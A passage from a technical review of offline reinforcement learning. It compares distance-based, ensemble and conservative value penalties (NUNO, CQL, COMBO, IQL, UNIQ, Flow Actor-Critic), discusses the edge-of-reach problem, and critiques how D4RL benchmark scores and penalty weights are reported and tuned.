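Wang and colleagues use data density to decide where to apply a penalty and disagreement to decide how large it should be. Their algorithm samples actions from the current policy and ranks them with a density model. It leaves the Q values of high-density actions unchanged and lowers the others by ω times the disagreement among the Q networks. If the networks all give an action the same overestimate, its Q value is not lowered, even when the density model correctly identifies the action as unfamiliar. The published rule for adjusting ω is also doubtful because it minimises ω² times the average disagreement, which would drive ω to zero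 and switch the penalty off.

NUNO, from Koprulu, Djeumou and Topcu (2025), in *Neural Stochastic Differential Equations for Uncertainty-Aware, Offline RL*, uses a single dynamics model with a distance estimate built in:

ds = f(s,a) dt + [σ(s,a) + h(η(s,a))] dW.

Over a short time dt, the state changes by f dt on average, plus a random disturbance dW scaled by the expression in brackets. The term σ represents randomness in the recorded system. The term η should grow with distance from the data, and h converts it into extra noise up to a fixed maximum. Simulated trajectories therefore become noisier as they leave the data. The policy's reward is r − λη, and the algorithm stops a trajectory when its accumulated η passes a threshold taken from the dataset.

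Koprulu and colleagues train η to be zero and flat at every record and to curve upwards in a small ball around it. They chose this over the average distance to all records, which, like DOGE's distance, handles separate clusters badly. Their method avoids a neighbour search, but its requirements conflict when two records are close together, because a function that is flat at both can't curve upwards all the way between them. Training can then only meet the requirements approximately. Outside the balls there are no training points, so η's growth there depends on how the network extrapolates. In three two-dimensional examples, η did separate the data from the empty space around them.

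To test η, they replaced it with σ in the penalty and the cut-off rule. The normalised scores were:

| Dataset | Using η | Using σ |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, random | 52.7 | 50.6 |
| Hopper, random | 73.2 | 71.7 |
| Walker2d, random | 27.7 | 18.3 |
| HalfCheetah, medium-expert | 97.0 | 10.5 |
| Hopper, medium-expert | 112.2 | 112.6 |
| Walker2d, medium-expert | 113.2 | 48.3 |

The medium-expert data come from two competent policies and cover a narrow range of behaviour, so many actions are unfamiliar. The distance estimate made a very large difference on two of the three medium-expert datasets. But σ is the noise predicted by a single model, which is closer to MOPO's penalty than to disagreement, so the test does not compare distance with disagreement among a true ensemble.

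NUNO also beat the ensemble methods by a wide margin on the random datasets, but λ was only 0.001 there. Koprulu and colleagues acknowledge that this is practically no penalty unless the uncertainty is very high. The margin is more likely due to NUNO's better dynamics model than to its penalty. The model has some physics built in, such as velocity being the rate of change of position, and it was generally much more accurate than an ensemble over long predictions.

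Morse neural networks offer another way to avoid both the neighbour search and the ensemble. As *Conservative Query and Adaptive Regularization for Offline RL Under Uncertainty Estimation* (2026) explains, a network f maps each input x to a feature vector, and a kernel compares that vector with a fixed target t. With a Gaussian kernel, the result is

M(x) = exp(−‖f(x) − t‖² / 2).

Training raises M at the recorded data points while keeping its total over the whole input space low, so the network learns to map familiar inputs close to t and other inputs further away. 1 − M(x) then serves as a measure of epistemic uncertainty.

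*Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Anti-Exploration* (2024) uses log M in the value update instead, which suits gradient-based optimisation better. For feature vectors at distances of 2, 5 and 10 from t, 1 − M is 0.86, 0.999996 and almost 1, so it is nearly flat far from the data. The corresponding values of −log M are 2, 12.5 and 50, which keep growing and so still give a clear direction back towards the data. This penalty is a squared distance to one learned point rather than to the nearest record. Like other learned distances, it fails if the network maps an unfamiliar input close to t, and with a single network there is no second prediction to reveal the mistake.

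## How does distance compare with conservative value methods?

Conservative value methods train the Q function to give cautious estimates. The best-known one, conservative Q-learning (CQL), bases its penalty on how often actions appear in the data rather than on how far they are from it.

### The terms of CQL

Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, train the Q function to minimise

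λ ( E_μ[Q(s,a)] − E_data[Q(s,a)] ) + ½ E_data[(Q(s,a) − y)²]

over the recorded states. The squared term is ordinary training towards the temporal-difference target y. E_μ is an average over actions that the current policy favours, so minimising it pushes their values down. E_data is an average over recorded actions, and its minus sign pushes their values up. In the usual version, μ gives each action a probability proportional to exp(Q(s,a)), so the highest estimates get most of the downward push.

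If every action had its own entry in a table, the minimum would be at

Q(s,a) = y − λ ( μ(a|s) / p(a|s) − 1 ),

where p(a|s) is the share of the records in state s that have action a. An action that the policy takes more often than the data do loses value, and one that it takes less often gains value.

For example, suppose an episode ends after one action, so y is just the average recorded reward. Action C has few records, and they happened to turn out well. With λ = 1 and μ equal to the policy, the estimates are:

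| Action | Share of records | Policy's probability | True value | Target y | CQL estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 20% | 10 | 10 | 10.67 |
| B | 30% | 20% | 8 | 8 | 8.33 |
| C | 10% | 60% | 8 | 12 | 7.00 |
| Policy's average | | | 8.4 | 10.8 | 8.0 |

The policy preferred C because of its inflated target. CQL makes A the best action again.

### What the lower bound covers

Kumar and colleagues prove that, at each recorded state, the policy's average estimated value is no higher than its true value, provided λ is large enough to outweigh sampling error. In the example, the estimated average is 8.0 and the true value is 8.4. The guarantee does not cover individual actions, so an action's estimate can still be too high, as A's is. With λ = 0.5, the estimated average would be 9.4, which is above the true value. The more records there are per state, the smaller λ needs to be.

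Without the upward push, every estimate would be a lower bound (9.67, 7.33 and 6.00 here), but the policy's average would fall to 7.0. Kumar and colleagues measured this underestimation on three Hopper datasets. CQL's predictions were 7 to 43 below the policy's true return, and predictions without the upward push were 23 to 157 below.

The policy also has to change slowly. If it switched entirely to A in the example, C's penalty would become a bonus and raise C's estimate to 13. The proof for the full algorithm therefore limits how far the policy can move at each update, and Kumar and colleagues give the policy a lower learning rate than the Q function.

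CQL lowers the policy's average value by λ times the Pearson χ² divergence between the policy and the behaviour policy (2.8 in the example), as *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) shows. Kumar and colleagues show that CQL in effect maximises the return in the recorded data minus λ times this divergence at each step, so CQL also fits the form r − λu, with the divergence as u.

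CQL's u depends on how common an action is in the data. In the steering example, where 95% of drivers go left round the tree, the penalty per step is 0.05λ for a policy that always goes left and 19λ for one that always goes right. A nearest-point penalty is the same for both. CQL's dependence on frequency can hurt performance when good actions are rare. *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* found that, on mixtures of expert and random data for two simulated robots, CQL's performance fell as the share of random data rose.

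### COMBO: the same idea with a dynamics model

CQL trains only on recorded states. Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *COMBO*, extend it to states that a learned dynamics model produces. COMBO runs the policy in the model, pushes Q down on the simulated state-action pairs and pushes it up on the recorded ones. The temporal-difference updates use a mixture, with a share f of recorded transitions and 1 − f of simulated ones. In a table, the result is

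Q(s,a) = y − λ (ρ − d) / (f d + (1 − f) ρ),

where ρ and d are the pair's frequencies in the simulated and recorded data, if the simulated transitions come from the current policy. A pair that is equally common in both has no penalty. A pair that appears only in simulation has a penalty of λ/(1 − f), or 2λ when f is 0.5, however far it is from the data.

COMBO's lower bound is weaker than CQL's because it covers only the average over starting states, so COMBO can overestimate the values of some recorded states. In exchange, COMBO can be less pessimistic. The condition for this is hard to check because it compares the policy's action probabilities with the behaviour policy's, partly in simulated states, where the dataset may contain no actions from which to estimate the behaviour policy.

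The main evidence for COMBO comes from tasks that differ from the recorded ones. In one, the data came from a simulated robot running, but the new task rewarded jumping. COMBO's return was 5,309, compared with 4,017 for MOPO and 741 for CQL. In another, a robot arm had to close a door using data collected for opening it. COMBO succeeded 98% of the time, MOPO 66% and CQL 37%. CQL's low scores fit the argument that training only on recorded states limits what a policy can learn.

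Yu and colleagues attribute COMBO's lead over MOPO to MOPO's uncertainty estimate, which predicted the model's error poorly in a linear regression. Lu and colleagues found fairly high rank correlations between the same estimate and the model's error on other tasks. An estimate can rank errors well even when a straight line fits the relationship poorly, but with a fixed λ the penalties must be roughly the right size as well as in the right order.

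### IQL: values from recorded actions only

Implicit Q-learning (IQL), which Geo-IQL extends with a distance penalty, never evaluates the Q function on actions that are not in the dataset. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning* (Kostrikov, Nair and Levine, 2021) fits V(s) by expectile regression, which weights each squared error (Q(s,a) − V(s))² by τ where Q is above V and by 1 − τ where it is below.

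With the recorded values 10, 8 and 12 from the example, V is:

- 9.60 when τ = 0.5, which is the ordinary average;
- 9.93 when τ = 0.7, the setting for locomotion;
- 10.67 when τ = 0.9, the setting for AntMaze;
- 11.78 when τ = 0.99.

As τ approaches 1, V approaches the highest recorded value. Kostrikov and colleagues prove that in this limit IQL finds the best value available within the data's support. With finite data, however, the highest recorded value may be the result of luck. Here V approaches 12, although the best action is worth only 10. Kostrikov and colleagues keep V separate from Q so that Q averages out luck in the transitions, but this works only if the action has enough records.

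The policy imitates recorded actions with weights proportional to exp(b(Q − V)), so a larger b gives more weight to actions with higher Q. With τ = 0.7 and b = 1, it would choose C 54% of the time, although C makes up 10% of the records. CQL would have lowered C's value in this case.

The policy can also take actions that the Q function never evaluated. Kostrikov and colleagues use a Gaussian policy, which has a single peak. If −1 and +1 are equally common in the data and equally good, the best-fitting Gaussian is centred on 0, so the car hits the tree.

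### Five differences from a distance penalty

| | Distance penalty | CQL | COMBO | IQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near miss or wild departure | penalty grows with distance | no difference in the loss | same penalty for all pairs seen only in simulation | neither is evaluated |
| Metric | required | not required | not required | not required |
| What is protected | model, policy or values | policy's average value at recorded states | policy's average value at starting states | targets for the Q function |
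| Main extra computation | neighbour search or score network | Q values of sampled actions | dynamics model and CQL's terms | one value network |
| Gradient-based planning | slopes for states and actions | slopes near recorded states | slopes near simulated states too | unreliable slopes for actions |

An action 0.01 from a recorded action gets a hundredth of the distance penalty of an action 1 away, or a ten-thousandth if the penalty is squared. CQL's loss doesn't include distance. If the values were stored in a table, the value of any unrecorded action that the policy favours would fall without limit, because no training target counteracts the decrease. A neural network limits this effect near the data, because raising the value of a recorded action also tends to raise the values of similar actions. CQL therefore usually penalises actions close to the data less, but how much less depends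 on the network, and no setting controls it directly.

CQL, COMBO and IQL don't need a distance metric that weighs metres against radians or states against actions. This is an advantage for images, where pixel distance is a poor measure of similarity. The network still treats some inputs as similar, but it learns which ones from rewards and transitions.

A distance penalty in a planner can keep both states and actions in the region where the dynamics model is accurate. CQL only changes value estimates. Kumar and colleagues note that its policy can still reach unfamiliar states in the real environment, and the lower bound doesn't cover those states.

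Kostrikov and colleagues rewrote CQL in the same software as IQL and found that a million updates took 80 minutes with CQL and 20 with IQL. All three value methods produce a policy that chooses each action with one pass through a network, whereas a score-guided planner has to optimise a new plan at every step. COMBO also has to train a dynamics model and simulate data with it.

Score matching trains a network to give a planner useful gradients around the data. A planner could use CQL's Q function to value the end of a plan, but CQL doesn't train on states outside the data, so the Q function's gradient at those states is arbitrary. IQL's Q function would be a worse choice because nothing in its training lowers the values of unrecorded actions. A planner following its gradient could find overestimated actions that IQL's own policy avoids.

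### The edge-of-reach problem

Model errors build up over long imagined trajectories, so MOPO and similar methods train a Q function on short ones that start from recorded states. *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Sims, Lu and colleagues, 2024) shows that cutting trajectories short creates a separate problem, even with a perfect model.

Suppose the recorded positions on a line run from 0 to 10, each step moves the agent by at most 1, and imagined trajectories last five steps. The agent can reach position 14.5 only on the last step, so the training data contain 14.5 as a next state s′ but never as a current state s. Updates therefore use its value in their targets but never correct it. If that value is too high, the policy learns to head for 14.5, and the overestimate spreads to earlier states. With γ = 0.99, an error of 100 at 14.5 is still about 96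 four steps earlier.

Sims and colleagues reproduced this failure in a two-dimensional task with the true dynamics. The learned values grew without limit, and the final policy moved toward an arbitrary edge-of-reach state regardless of reward. Supplying correct values for only the edge-of-reach states, which were 0.4% of the states in training, solved the problem completely.

They then replaced the learned model with the true simulator in nine D4RL tasks. The comparison is with MOBILE, a recent method that penalises disagreement within an ensemble of models:

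| Dataset | MOBILE, learned model | Same method, true dynamics |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, medium | 74.6 | 72.2 |
| HalfCheetah, mixed | 71.7 | 72.2 |
| HalfCheetah, medium-expert | 108.2 | 84.9 |
| Hopper, medium | 106.6 | 17.2 |
| Hopper, mixed | 103.9 | 71.5 |
| Hopper, medium-expert | 112.6 | 6.1 |
| Walker2d, medium | 87.7 | 7.2 |
| Walker2d, mixed | 89.9 | 7.9 |
| Walker2d, medium-expert | 115.2 | 7.7 |

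A perfect model made the results much worse on most tasks, though not on two of the HalfCheetah datasets. The penalties of MOPO, MOReL and MOBILE all measure the model's uncertainty, so with the true dynamics they are zero and the three methods become the same algorithm. (In a random environment, MOPO's penalty would not vanish, because it measures predicted noise.)

Sims and colleagues conclude that these penalties had mainly been hiding the edge-of-reach problem, since model uncertainty tends to be high in edge-of-reach states. On Walker2d, Q values passed 10¹⁰ while rewards in the learned model averaged about 4 per step, the same as in the real simulator, so exaggerated rewards cannot explain the large Q values. But the overlap is only partial, since the correlation between MOPO's penalty and a direct indicator of edge-of-reach states was 0.27 to 0.49.

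Their own remedy, RAVL, takes the lowest of several Q estimates in each target. After they retuned one setting, it scored at least 76 on all nine datasets with the true dynamics.

COMBO's penalty doesn't vanish with a perfect model, because it compares how often state-action pairs occur in the imagined data and in the dataset. Sims and colleagues still expect COMBO to fail, because it lowers values only at current states in the imagined data, and edge-of-reach states never appear as current states. Their experiment did not include COMBO. CQL and IQL use no imagined trajectories, so they avoid the problem as long as the dataset contains complete episodes.

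### Would a distance penalty survive a perfect model?

Distance depends on where the records are, so position 14.5 stays 4.5 from the data however good the model is. But a penalty of a few units of reward is too small to offset a value that grows to 10¹⁰. Sims and colleagues did not test distance penalties, so it is unknown how much one would help.

A distance limit might work better than a gradual penalty. Suppose an imagined trajectory ends with a fixed low value once it is more than 3 from the data, which here means beyond position 13. The agent can reach every position up to 13 within three steps, so it can continue from each one, and their values get trained. Positions beyond 13 have a fixed value that needs no training. In this example, the limit removes all edge-of-reach states.

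With trajectories of only one step, though, position 10.5 is at the edge and only 0.5 from the data, so the limit would have to exclude almost everything new. Distance to the recorded data is also a slightly inaccurate guide to which values are untrained. Position 12 is 2 away from the data, but its value is trained properly. Distance to the current states in the imagined data would identify the untrained values more exactly. Suh and colleagues' planner avoids the issue because it adds up predicted rewards over a whole plan and uses no Q function.

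### Adapting caution to the data

CQL and IQL normally use the same λ or τ in every state, even if some states have thousands of similar records and others have almost none. *UNIQ*, from June 2026, lets IQL's τ vary between states. It trains three value networks at each of three values of τ and measures uncertainty as the spread among the three networks at the middle value. It also holds out a fifth of the data and measures how far V(s) is from r + γV(s′) on those transitions. It then divides the spread by the 90th percentile of these errors to get a calibrated uncertainty u(s).

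In most tasks, UNIQ lowers τ from about 0.9 when u is 0 to 0.7 when u is 1 and 0.5 when u is 2. Familiar states therefore get a value near that of their best recorded action, and unfamiliar ones get an average. UNIQ also subtracts λ times the spread from the values in the Q function's targets.

On nine D4RL locomotion datasets, UNIQ averaged 85.2, compared with 81.6 for IQL and 92.9 for EDAC, which uses a much larger ensemble. The evidence that adaptive τ caused the improvement over IQL is weak. In a test on four of the datasets with λ = 1 and one training run each, a fixed τ averaged 49.1 and the adaptive one 48.0. On Hopper's replay data, which come from a policy still in training, the score was 13.7 with λ = 1 and 58.1 with λ = 0, so the hand-chosen λ mattered much more than adapting τ. The full method scored 59.3 on that dataset in the single run, far below the 101.6 in the main results.

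The conformal step in UNIQ also guarantees less than its name suggests. The percentile bounds temporal-difference errors on new transitions from the same source, but UNIQ uses it to rescale the spread between networks, which is a different quantity. The paper acknowledges that this gives one scale factor for the whole task rather than a guarantee for each state.

Chae, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Flow Actor-Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, base their caution on an explicit estimate of data density. They train a flow model, a network that gradually transforms random noise into actions like the recorded ones. Unlike most diffusion models, it also gives a usable estimate of the density p̂(a|s). The Q function's loss then includes λ times the average of w(s,a)Q(s,a) over the policy's actions, where

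w(s,a) = max(0, 1 − p̂(a|s)/ε).

An action with estimated density p̂ of ε or more has no penalty, one with half that density has a weight w of 0.5, and one with almost no density has a weight near 1. The threshold ε comes from the densities of recorded actions. It can be the lowest density in the whole dataset or vary with the records in each batch. An advantage over distance is that w doesn't depend on the units of the actions, because changing them multiplies p̂ and ε by the same factor.

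Near the records, w can penalize small departures lightly, as a distance penalty does. Farther away, it levels off at 1, so it doesn't distinguish an action slightly outside the data from one far outside. Flow Actor-Critic also applies a distance penalty to the policy itself, which is the squared difference between the policy's action and the flow model's action when both start from the same noise.

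The main test used 50 tasks from OGBench, a newer benchmark of mazes, object manipulation and puzzles. Flow Actor-Critic averaged 60.3, compared with 43.6 for FQL, which has the same kind of policy and distance penalty but no density penalty on Q. A good part of the gap comes from one group of puzzle tasks, where Flow Actor-Critic scored 100 and FQL scored 29.6. Without that group, the averages are 55.9 and 45.2.

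In a more direct test of the density penalty, Chae and colleagues drew up to 50 actions from each trained policy and carried out the one with the highest Q value. Drawing more actions makes it more likely that at least one has an overestimated Q value. FQL's performance fell sharply as the number of actions grew, while Flow Actor-Critic's stayed about the same, which suggests that its Q function overestimates fewer of the actions its policy proposes. However, the density estimate covers only actions in a given state and does not measure whether the state itself is familiar.

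## What do benchmark scores show about these methods?

Most of these methods have been tested on the same D4RL datasets, but ranking them by score may be misleading. The table gives normalised scores for each kind of data, averaged over three simulated robots (HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d). Random data come from untrained policies, medium data from a partly trained policy, and replay data from everything recorded while that policy was training. Medium-expert data come half from the partly trained policy and half from an expert.

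| Method | Basis of its caution | Random | Medium | Replay | Medium-expert | All twelve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | copies the data | 2.3 | 56.9 | 26.9 | 71.7 | 39.5 |
| CQL (2020) | action frequency | 12.2 | 58.3 | 72.6 | 101.9 | 61.3 |
| IQL (2021) | recorded actions only | 8.3 | 64.0 | 70.9 | 95.9 | 59.8 |
| EDAC (2021) | lowest of several Q estimates | 23.4 | 86.7 | 83.1 | 110.6 | 76.0 |
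| DOGE (2022) | average distance | 13.3 | 76.9 | 68.8 | 97.3 | 64.1 |
| SGP (2023) | learned distance gradient | 19.7 | 47.8 | – | 91.3 | – |
| PRDC (2023) | nearest-point distance | 19.6 | 83.0 | 82.4 | 105.0 | 72.5 |
| SUMO (2024) | nearest-neighbour search | 31.2 | 94.4 | 88.1 | 112.4 | 81.5 |
| NUNO (2025) | learned distance | 51.2 | 86.3 | 90.4 | 107.5 | 83.8 |
| VIPO (2025) | inconsistency in the value function | 32.0 | 93.6 | 95.1 | 113.6 | 83.6 |
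| NEUBAY (2026) | disagreement, as a cut-off only | 31.9 | 79.7 | 94.0 | 115.0 | 80.1 |

The scores for imitation, CQL, IQL, DOGE and PRDC come from Ran and colleagues. Those for EDAC, SUMO, VIPO and NEUBAY come from *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, which introduced NEUBAY. The scores for SGP and NUNO come from their own papers.

The distance methods of 2022 and 2023 now score well below the best methods. PRDC averages 11 points less than VIPO and also scores below EDAC, an ensemble method from 2021. But *SUMO* (2024), which estimates a dynamics model's uncertainty with a nearest-neighbour search, is close to the top, and so is NUNO. The four best averages are within four points of one another, although one method uses neighbours, one a learned distance, one the value function and one no penalty. There is little reason in these scores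 to think that the choice of uncertainty measure decides the ranking.

NUNO's lead over VIPO is also doubtful. Koprulu and colleagues report the best score from each training run, while NEUBAY's scores come from the final policy. If a policy's measured score fluctuates around 80 with a standard deviation of 5, the best of 100 independent measurements averages about 92.5. NUNO also uses the true reward function. A version that learns the reward from the data averages 82.4 and scores 53.7 instead of 73.2 on random Hopper data.

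### Three scores for the same baseline

Suh and colleagues emphasise that SGP outperforms MOPO, the ensemble-based method of Yu and colleagues, on many tasks. SGP has the higher mean on seven of nine datasets. However, other papers list very different scores for MOPO:

| MOPO's scores as listed in | MOPO's average over the nine datasets | Datasets where SGP scores higher |
|---|---|---|
| the SGP paper | 31.2 | 7 |
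| the NUNO paper | 46.4 | 4 |
| the NEUBAY paper | 64.8 | 2 |

SGP's own average is 52.9, so the choice of MOPO scores decides which method looks better.

Different dataset versions are probably part of the explanation. D4RL's locomotion data has changed since 2020, and most papers now use v2. The SGP paper appears to use MOPO's original 2020 scores, which predate v2. Koprulu and colleagues copied the scores for three other methods from their original papers, which had used v2, but took MOPO's from a later rerun.

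The SGP table may mix scores from different dataset versions. Its CQL scores on medium and medium-expert data are identical to the v2 scores that Ran and colleagues list. But on random HalfCheetah data, its CQL score is 35.4, while theirs is 20.0.

The dataset version can't fully explain the differences in MOPO's reported scores, because the NUNO and NEUBAY papers both use v2. MOPO averages 49.4 over all twelve datasets in the NUNO paper and 70.3 in the NEUBAY paper. On Hopper's replay data, it scores 32.7 in one paper and 103.5 in the other. The remaining causes are differences in code, settings and training length. The 21-point gap between the two MOPO averages is larger than the 13-point gap between the higher one and VIPO's average.

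Even if SGP reliably beat MOPO, that would be weak evidence for the distance penalty itself, because the methods differ in much more than their uncertainty measures. SGP optimises a new plan at every step with a single dynamics model, while MOPO trains a policy inside an ensemble of models.

SGP's weakest result was on medium Walker2d data, where it scored 36.2 against 75.3 for plain imitation, a baseline that isn't disputed. One possible reason is that SGP plans only five steps ahead and has no value function, so a fall on the sixth step doesn't count against a plan. Imitation can avoid the fall without predicting it if the recorded policy usually stayed upright. But SGP scored 109.2 on medium-expert Hopper data with the same short horizon, so this can't be the full explanation.

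### Totals and counts of wins

DOGE's published total over the twelve locomotion datasets is 768.6, compared with 726.1 for CQL. The CQL total contains an addition error. Its twelve scores add up to 735.1, which reduces DOGE's lead from 42.5 points to 33.5. DOGE leads by 40.1 points on the medium Hopper dataset alone (98.6 against 58.5), so CQL is 6.6 points ahead on the other eleven combined.

PRDC had the highest mean on 13 of 18 tasks, eight in locomotion and five in AntMaze. This count depends on which methods are compared. Ran and colleagues did not include EDAC, and adding its published scores would remove six of the eight locomotion wins. The count also ignores the size of the margins. PRDC won on Walker2d's replay data, 92.0 to 91.6, and lost on Hopper's, 100.1 to 100.2.

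PRDC's results on AntMaze are more impressive. It averaged 75.9 over the six mazes, compared with 67.2 for DOGE and 64.8 for IQL. The NEUBAY paper reports 64.9 as the best average for a model-based method and 28.8 for NEUBAY. Stitching together parts of different trajectories helps in these mazes, and PRDC may benefit from being able to use an action from a neighbouring state. But Ran and colleagues used different settings for each maze size, so some of PRDC's lead may come from tuning.

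### An 18-point gain on Hopper

Geo-IQL adds a distance penalty to IQL's rewards. On Hopper's replay data, Wanjari reports 98.94 for Geo-IQL and 80.09 for IQL, a gain of almost 19 points. Earlier papers list IQL at 94.7 on the same v2 dataset. Measured against that score, the gain would be about 4 points.

Wanjari was right to rerun the baseline, because a copied score would also reflect differences in code and evaluation. But IQL's results varied widely, with a standard deviation of 21.80 over five training runs, compared with 5.33 for Geo-IQL. Four runs at 90 and one at 40 would give about the same mean and spread as Wanjari's IQL runs, so a single failed run could account for much of the gain. A standard 95% confidence interval for the gain runs from about −8 to 46 points. If the true gain were 19 points, it would take about a dozen runs of each method to have a good chance of detecting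 it.

The smaller spread may be a benefit, since a hospital or a factory would train one policy and depend on how well that one performs. But a spread is even harder to estimate from five runs than a mean.

Wanjari's other baselines also differ from the published ones, and not always in the same direction:

| Hopper, replay data | Wanjari's run | Listed by Ran and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 51.87 | 18.1 |
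| CQL | 82.60 | 95.0 |
| IQL | 80.09 | 94.7 |

Even the score for imitation, the simplest method here, differs by 34 points between two tables that use the same data, so the low IQL score doesn't look deliberate. The claim of a clear gain depends on one dataset, because Geo-IQL scored about the same as IQL on the other two robots (42.5 against 43.7 on HalfCheetah and 82.1 against 80.2 on Walker2d).

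### Choosing λ without the real environment

Every distance method has settings to choose, most importantly the penalty weight λ. Researchers usually train a policy with each candidate value, run the policies in the simulator and keep the best one. The NEUBAY paper calls this common practice in offline benchmarking and follows it, reporting the best result for each dataset. Koprulu and colleagues also chose the length of imagined trajectories, the cut-off and λ for each task by the resulting score.

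Offline learning is meant for situations where nobody can compare values of λ by trying out the resulting policies. In a hospital, testing ten values would mean treating ten groups of patients with untried policies.

Choosing the penalty weight λ by the return that the learned dynamics model predicts always favours the smallest value, however wrong the model is. With a smaller penalty, an optimiser that works properly will find a policy whose predicted return is at least as high. Subtracting the penalty before comparing doesn't help, since the best penalised return also rises as λ falls.

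*User-Interactive Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) argues more generally that tuning how closely a policy should follow the data requires knowing where the evaluation method stops being reliable. The paper instead lets the user adjust this setting while the finished policy is running. This avoids having to choose the setting offline, but only works where a person can watch the system and step in before a bad setting does damage.

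The noise level σ is easier to choose because the learned score can be checked without running trials. PRDC's state weight β has no comparable test. Relative to the size of the Q values, PRDC's penalty weight is also 16 times smaller on HalfCheetah than on Hopper, and there is no obvious way to work out that difference from the datasets alone.

The NEUBAY paper measures how much λ matters by adding a penalty on ensemble disagreement to NEUBAY and keeping everything else the same. The disagreement is divided by its average over the dataset, so that a given λ would be roughly comparable across tasks.

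| λ | D4RL locomotion | NeoRL locomotion |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.1 | 64.7 |
| 0.04 | 79.8 | 61.5 |
| 0.2 | 80.4 | 59.8 |
| 1 | 73.1 | 58.3 |
| 5 | 57.4 | 42.5 |

A small penalty hardly changes the average score on D4RL, but the penalty greatly raises scores on some datasets and greatly lowers them on others. With the best λ for each dataset, the score on medium Hopper data rose from 54.2 to 105.8, and on random Hopper data from 24.5 to 48.2. Replacing just these two scores would raise NEUBAY's average to 86.4 and put it above every method in the first table. Someone without access to the simulator would not know which λ to use for each dataset. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the penalty, because the researchers had tuned the other settings with λ at zero.

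*A Clean Slate for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes several attempts to address the problem. Kurenkov and Kolesnikov showed how each algorithm's performance changes with the number of evaluations in the real environment, which papers often don't report. Konyushova and colleagues allowed a limited number of trials and used a bandit algorithm, which balances trying new options against repeating good ones, to choose the next candidate policy to test.

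The ranking of two methods can change with the number of settings tried. Suppose method X scores 60 with any settings, while method Y's score varies with its settings, with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10. With one randomly chosen setting, Y scores below X on average. If its developers test ten settings and keep the best, Y averages about 65. A table that shows only the best scores would then rank Y first, even though X is the better choice for anyone who can try only one setting.

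### Newer benchmarks

NeoRL uses the same three robots but records more cautious policies, as a real operator might. Its low, medium and high datasets come from policies that earn about 25%, 50% and 75% of an expert's return. These policies vary their actions less than D4RL's, so the data cover a narrower range. Koprulu and colleagues report these averages:

| Method | Low | Medium | High | All nine |
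|---|---|---|---|---|
| NUNO | 44.0 | 80.8 | 87.0 | 70.6 |
| NUNO, learned reward | 44.7 | 73.5 | 85.8 | 68.0 |
| MOBILE | 36.6 | 63.7 | 81.9 | 60.7 |
| CQL | 33.0 | 58.8 | 76.4 | 56.1 |
| Imitation | 24.2 | 49.7 | 62.3 | 45.4 |
| MOPO | 19.3 | 34.4 | 31.8 | 28.5 |

NUNO does well here, including on the low-quality data, and learning the reward lowers its scores only slightly. The NEUBAY paper lists a higher average for VIPO, 73.3. NUNO's scores are again the best from each run.

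NUNO's gains on the low-quality data are weak evidence that the distance penalty helps. Its clearest leads there are on Hopper and Walker2d, where λ was only 0.001. On HalfCheetah, where λ was 1, NUNO scored 52.5 and MOBILE scored 54.7. NUNO also uses its distance estimate to cut imagined trajectories short, which may have helped. But the pattern matches the results on the random D4RL data, where NUNO's better dynamics model was the more likely cause of its gains.

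The OGBench results are even less informative about the effect of distance penalties, because Flow Actor-Critic and the competing method FQL both apply the same kind of distance penalty to the policy. Testing either method without that penalty would show how much it contributes.

### What a fair comparison would hold fixed

Two existing experiments come close to isolating the effect of the uncertainty measure. Koprulu and colleagues replaced η with σ in NUNO and changed nothing else, but they did not test ensemble disagreement. *SUMO* adds its nearest-neighbour estimate to various existing algorithms and improves their performance, which is more informative than comparing two complete systems.

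A fuller test would use the same set of trained dynamics models for every version. If the ensemble version averaged the predictions of several networks and the distance version used only one, the ensemble version might score higher just because its predictions were better. This risk is serious, since reducing NEUBAY's ensemble from 100 networks to five lowered its D4RL average from 80.1 to 65.9. The distance version should therefore use the same averaged predictions but ignore the disagreement among the networks.

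The rule for ending imagined trajectories matters even more. NEUBAY stops a trajectory when disagreement exceeds a threshold taken from the dataset. It averaged 80.1 with the threshold at the highest disagreement in the data, and 22.5 with the threshold at the 90th percentile. A comparison of penalties should therefore use the same stopping rule or the same fixed trajectory length throughout.

A controlled experiment would keep the datasets, models, stopping rule and planner fixed and change only the penalty u in the objective r − λu. It could compare exact distance, a learned distance, ensemble disagreement and no penalty. The comparison should be run once with a gradient-based version of the planner and once with a sampling version, because disagreement may have local minima that hurt only the gradient-based one. SGP's learned gradient gives no penalty value, so the sampling version would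 need a separate estimate of the distance.

λ can't have the same value for every measure, since a distance of 1 and a disagreement of 1 mean different things. A fair rule is to divide each measure by its average over held-out data and then try the same list of λ values for each. Exact distance has to use held-out records here because it is zero on the training records. The results should include the score for every λ, or at least the expected score after one, three and ten real trials. A measure that works with a λ fixed in advance is more useful offline than one that reaches a slightly higher peak after a search.

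Each version would also need enough training runs to measure a difference of a few points, and the scores would need to come from the final policy. If the standard deviation is 5, reliably detecting a 4-point difference takes about 25 runs of each version. With a standard deviation near 22, as in Wanjari's IQL runs on Hopper, it would take almost 500.

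## Does staying close to the data rule out good decisions?

The best available action can be far from every recorded example, for instance when the dataset comes from an overcautious operator. A distance penalty still lowers that action's score, because distance reflects how little the data support a prediction, not how bad the outcome will be. Suh and colleagues accept this objection to their own planner, which they say discourages extrapolation "by construction".

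### What a penalty can cost

The possible loss has a limit. Suppose the model's predictions are right, so the penalty has nothing to protect against. Let R be a plan's total reward and U its total distance from the data. If the search finds the plan x̂ with the highest penalised score, that plan scores at least as well as the truly best plan x*:

R(x̂) − λU(x̂) ≥ R(x*) − λU(x*).

Since U(x̂) can't be negative, R(x̂) is at least R(x*) − λU(x*), so the penalty lowers the reward by at most λU(x*). With λ = 0.1, if the best plan x* has 60 steps at a distance of 0.5 from the data and the rest match records in the data, the loss is at most 3 units of reward. With only three such steps, the loss is at most 0.15. If every step matches a record, the penalty doesn't lower the reward, even if nobody has taken those steps in that order.

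### New routes from familiar steps

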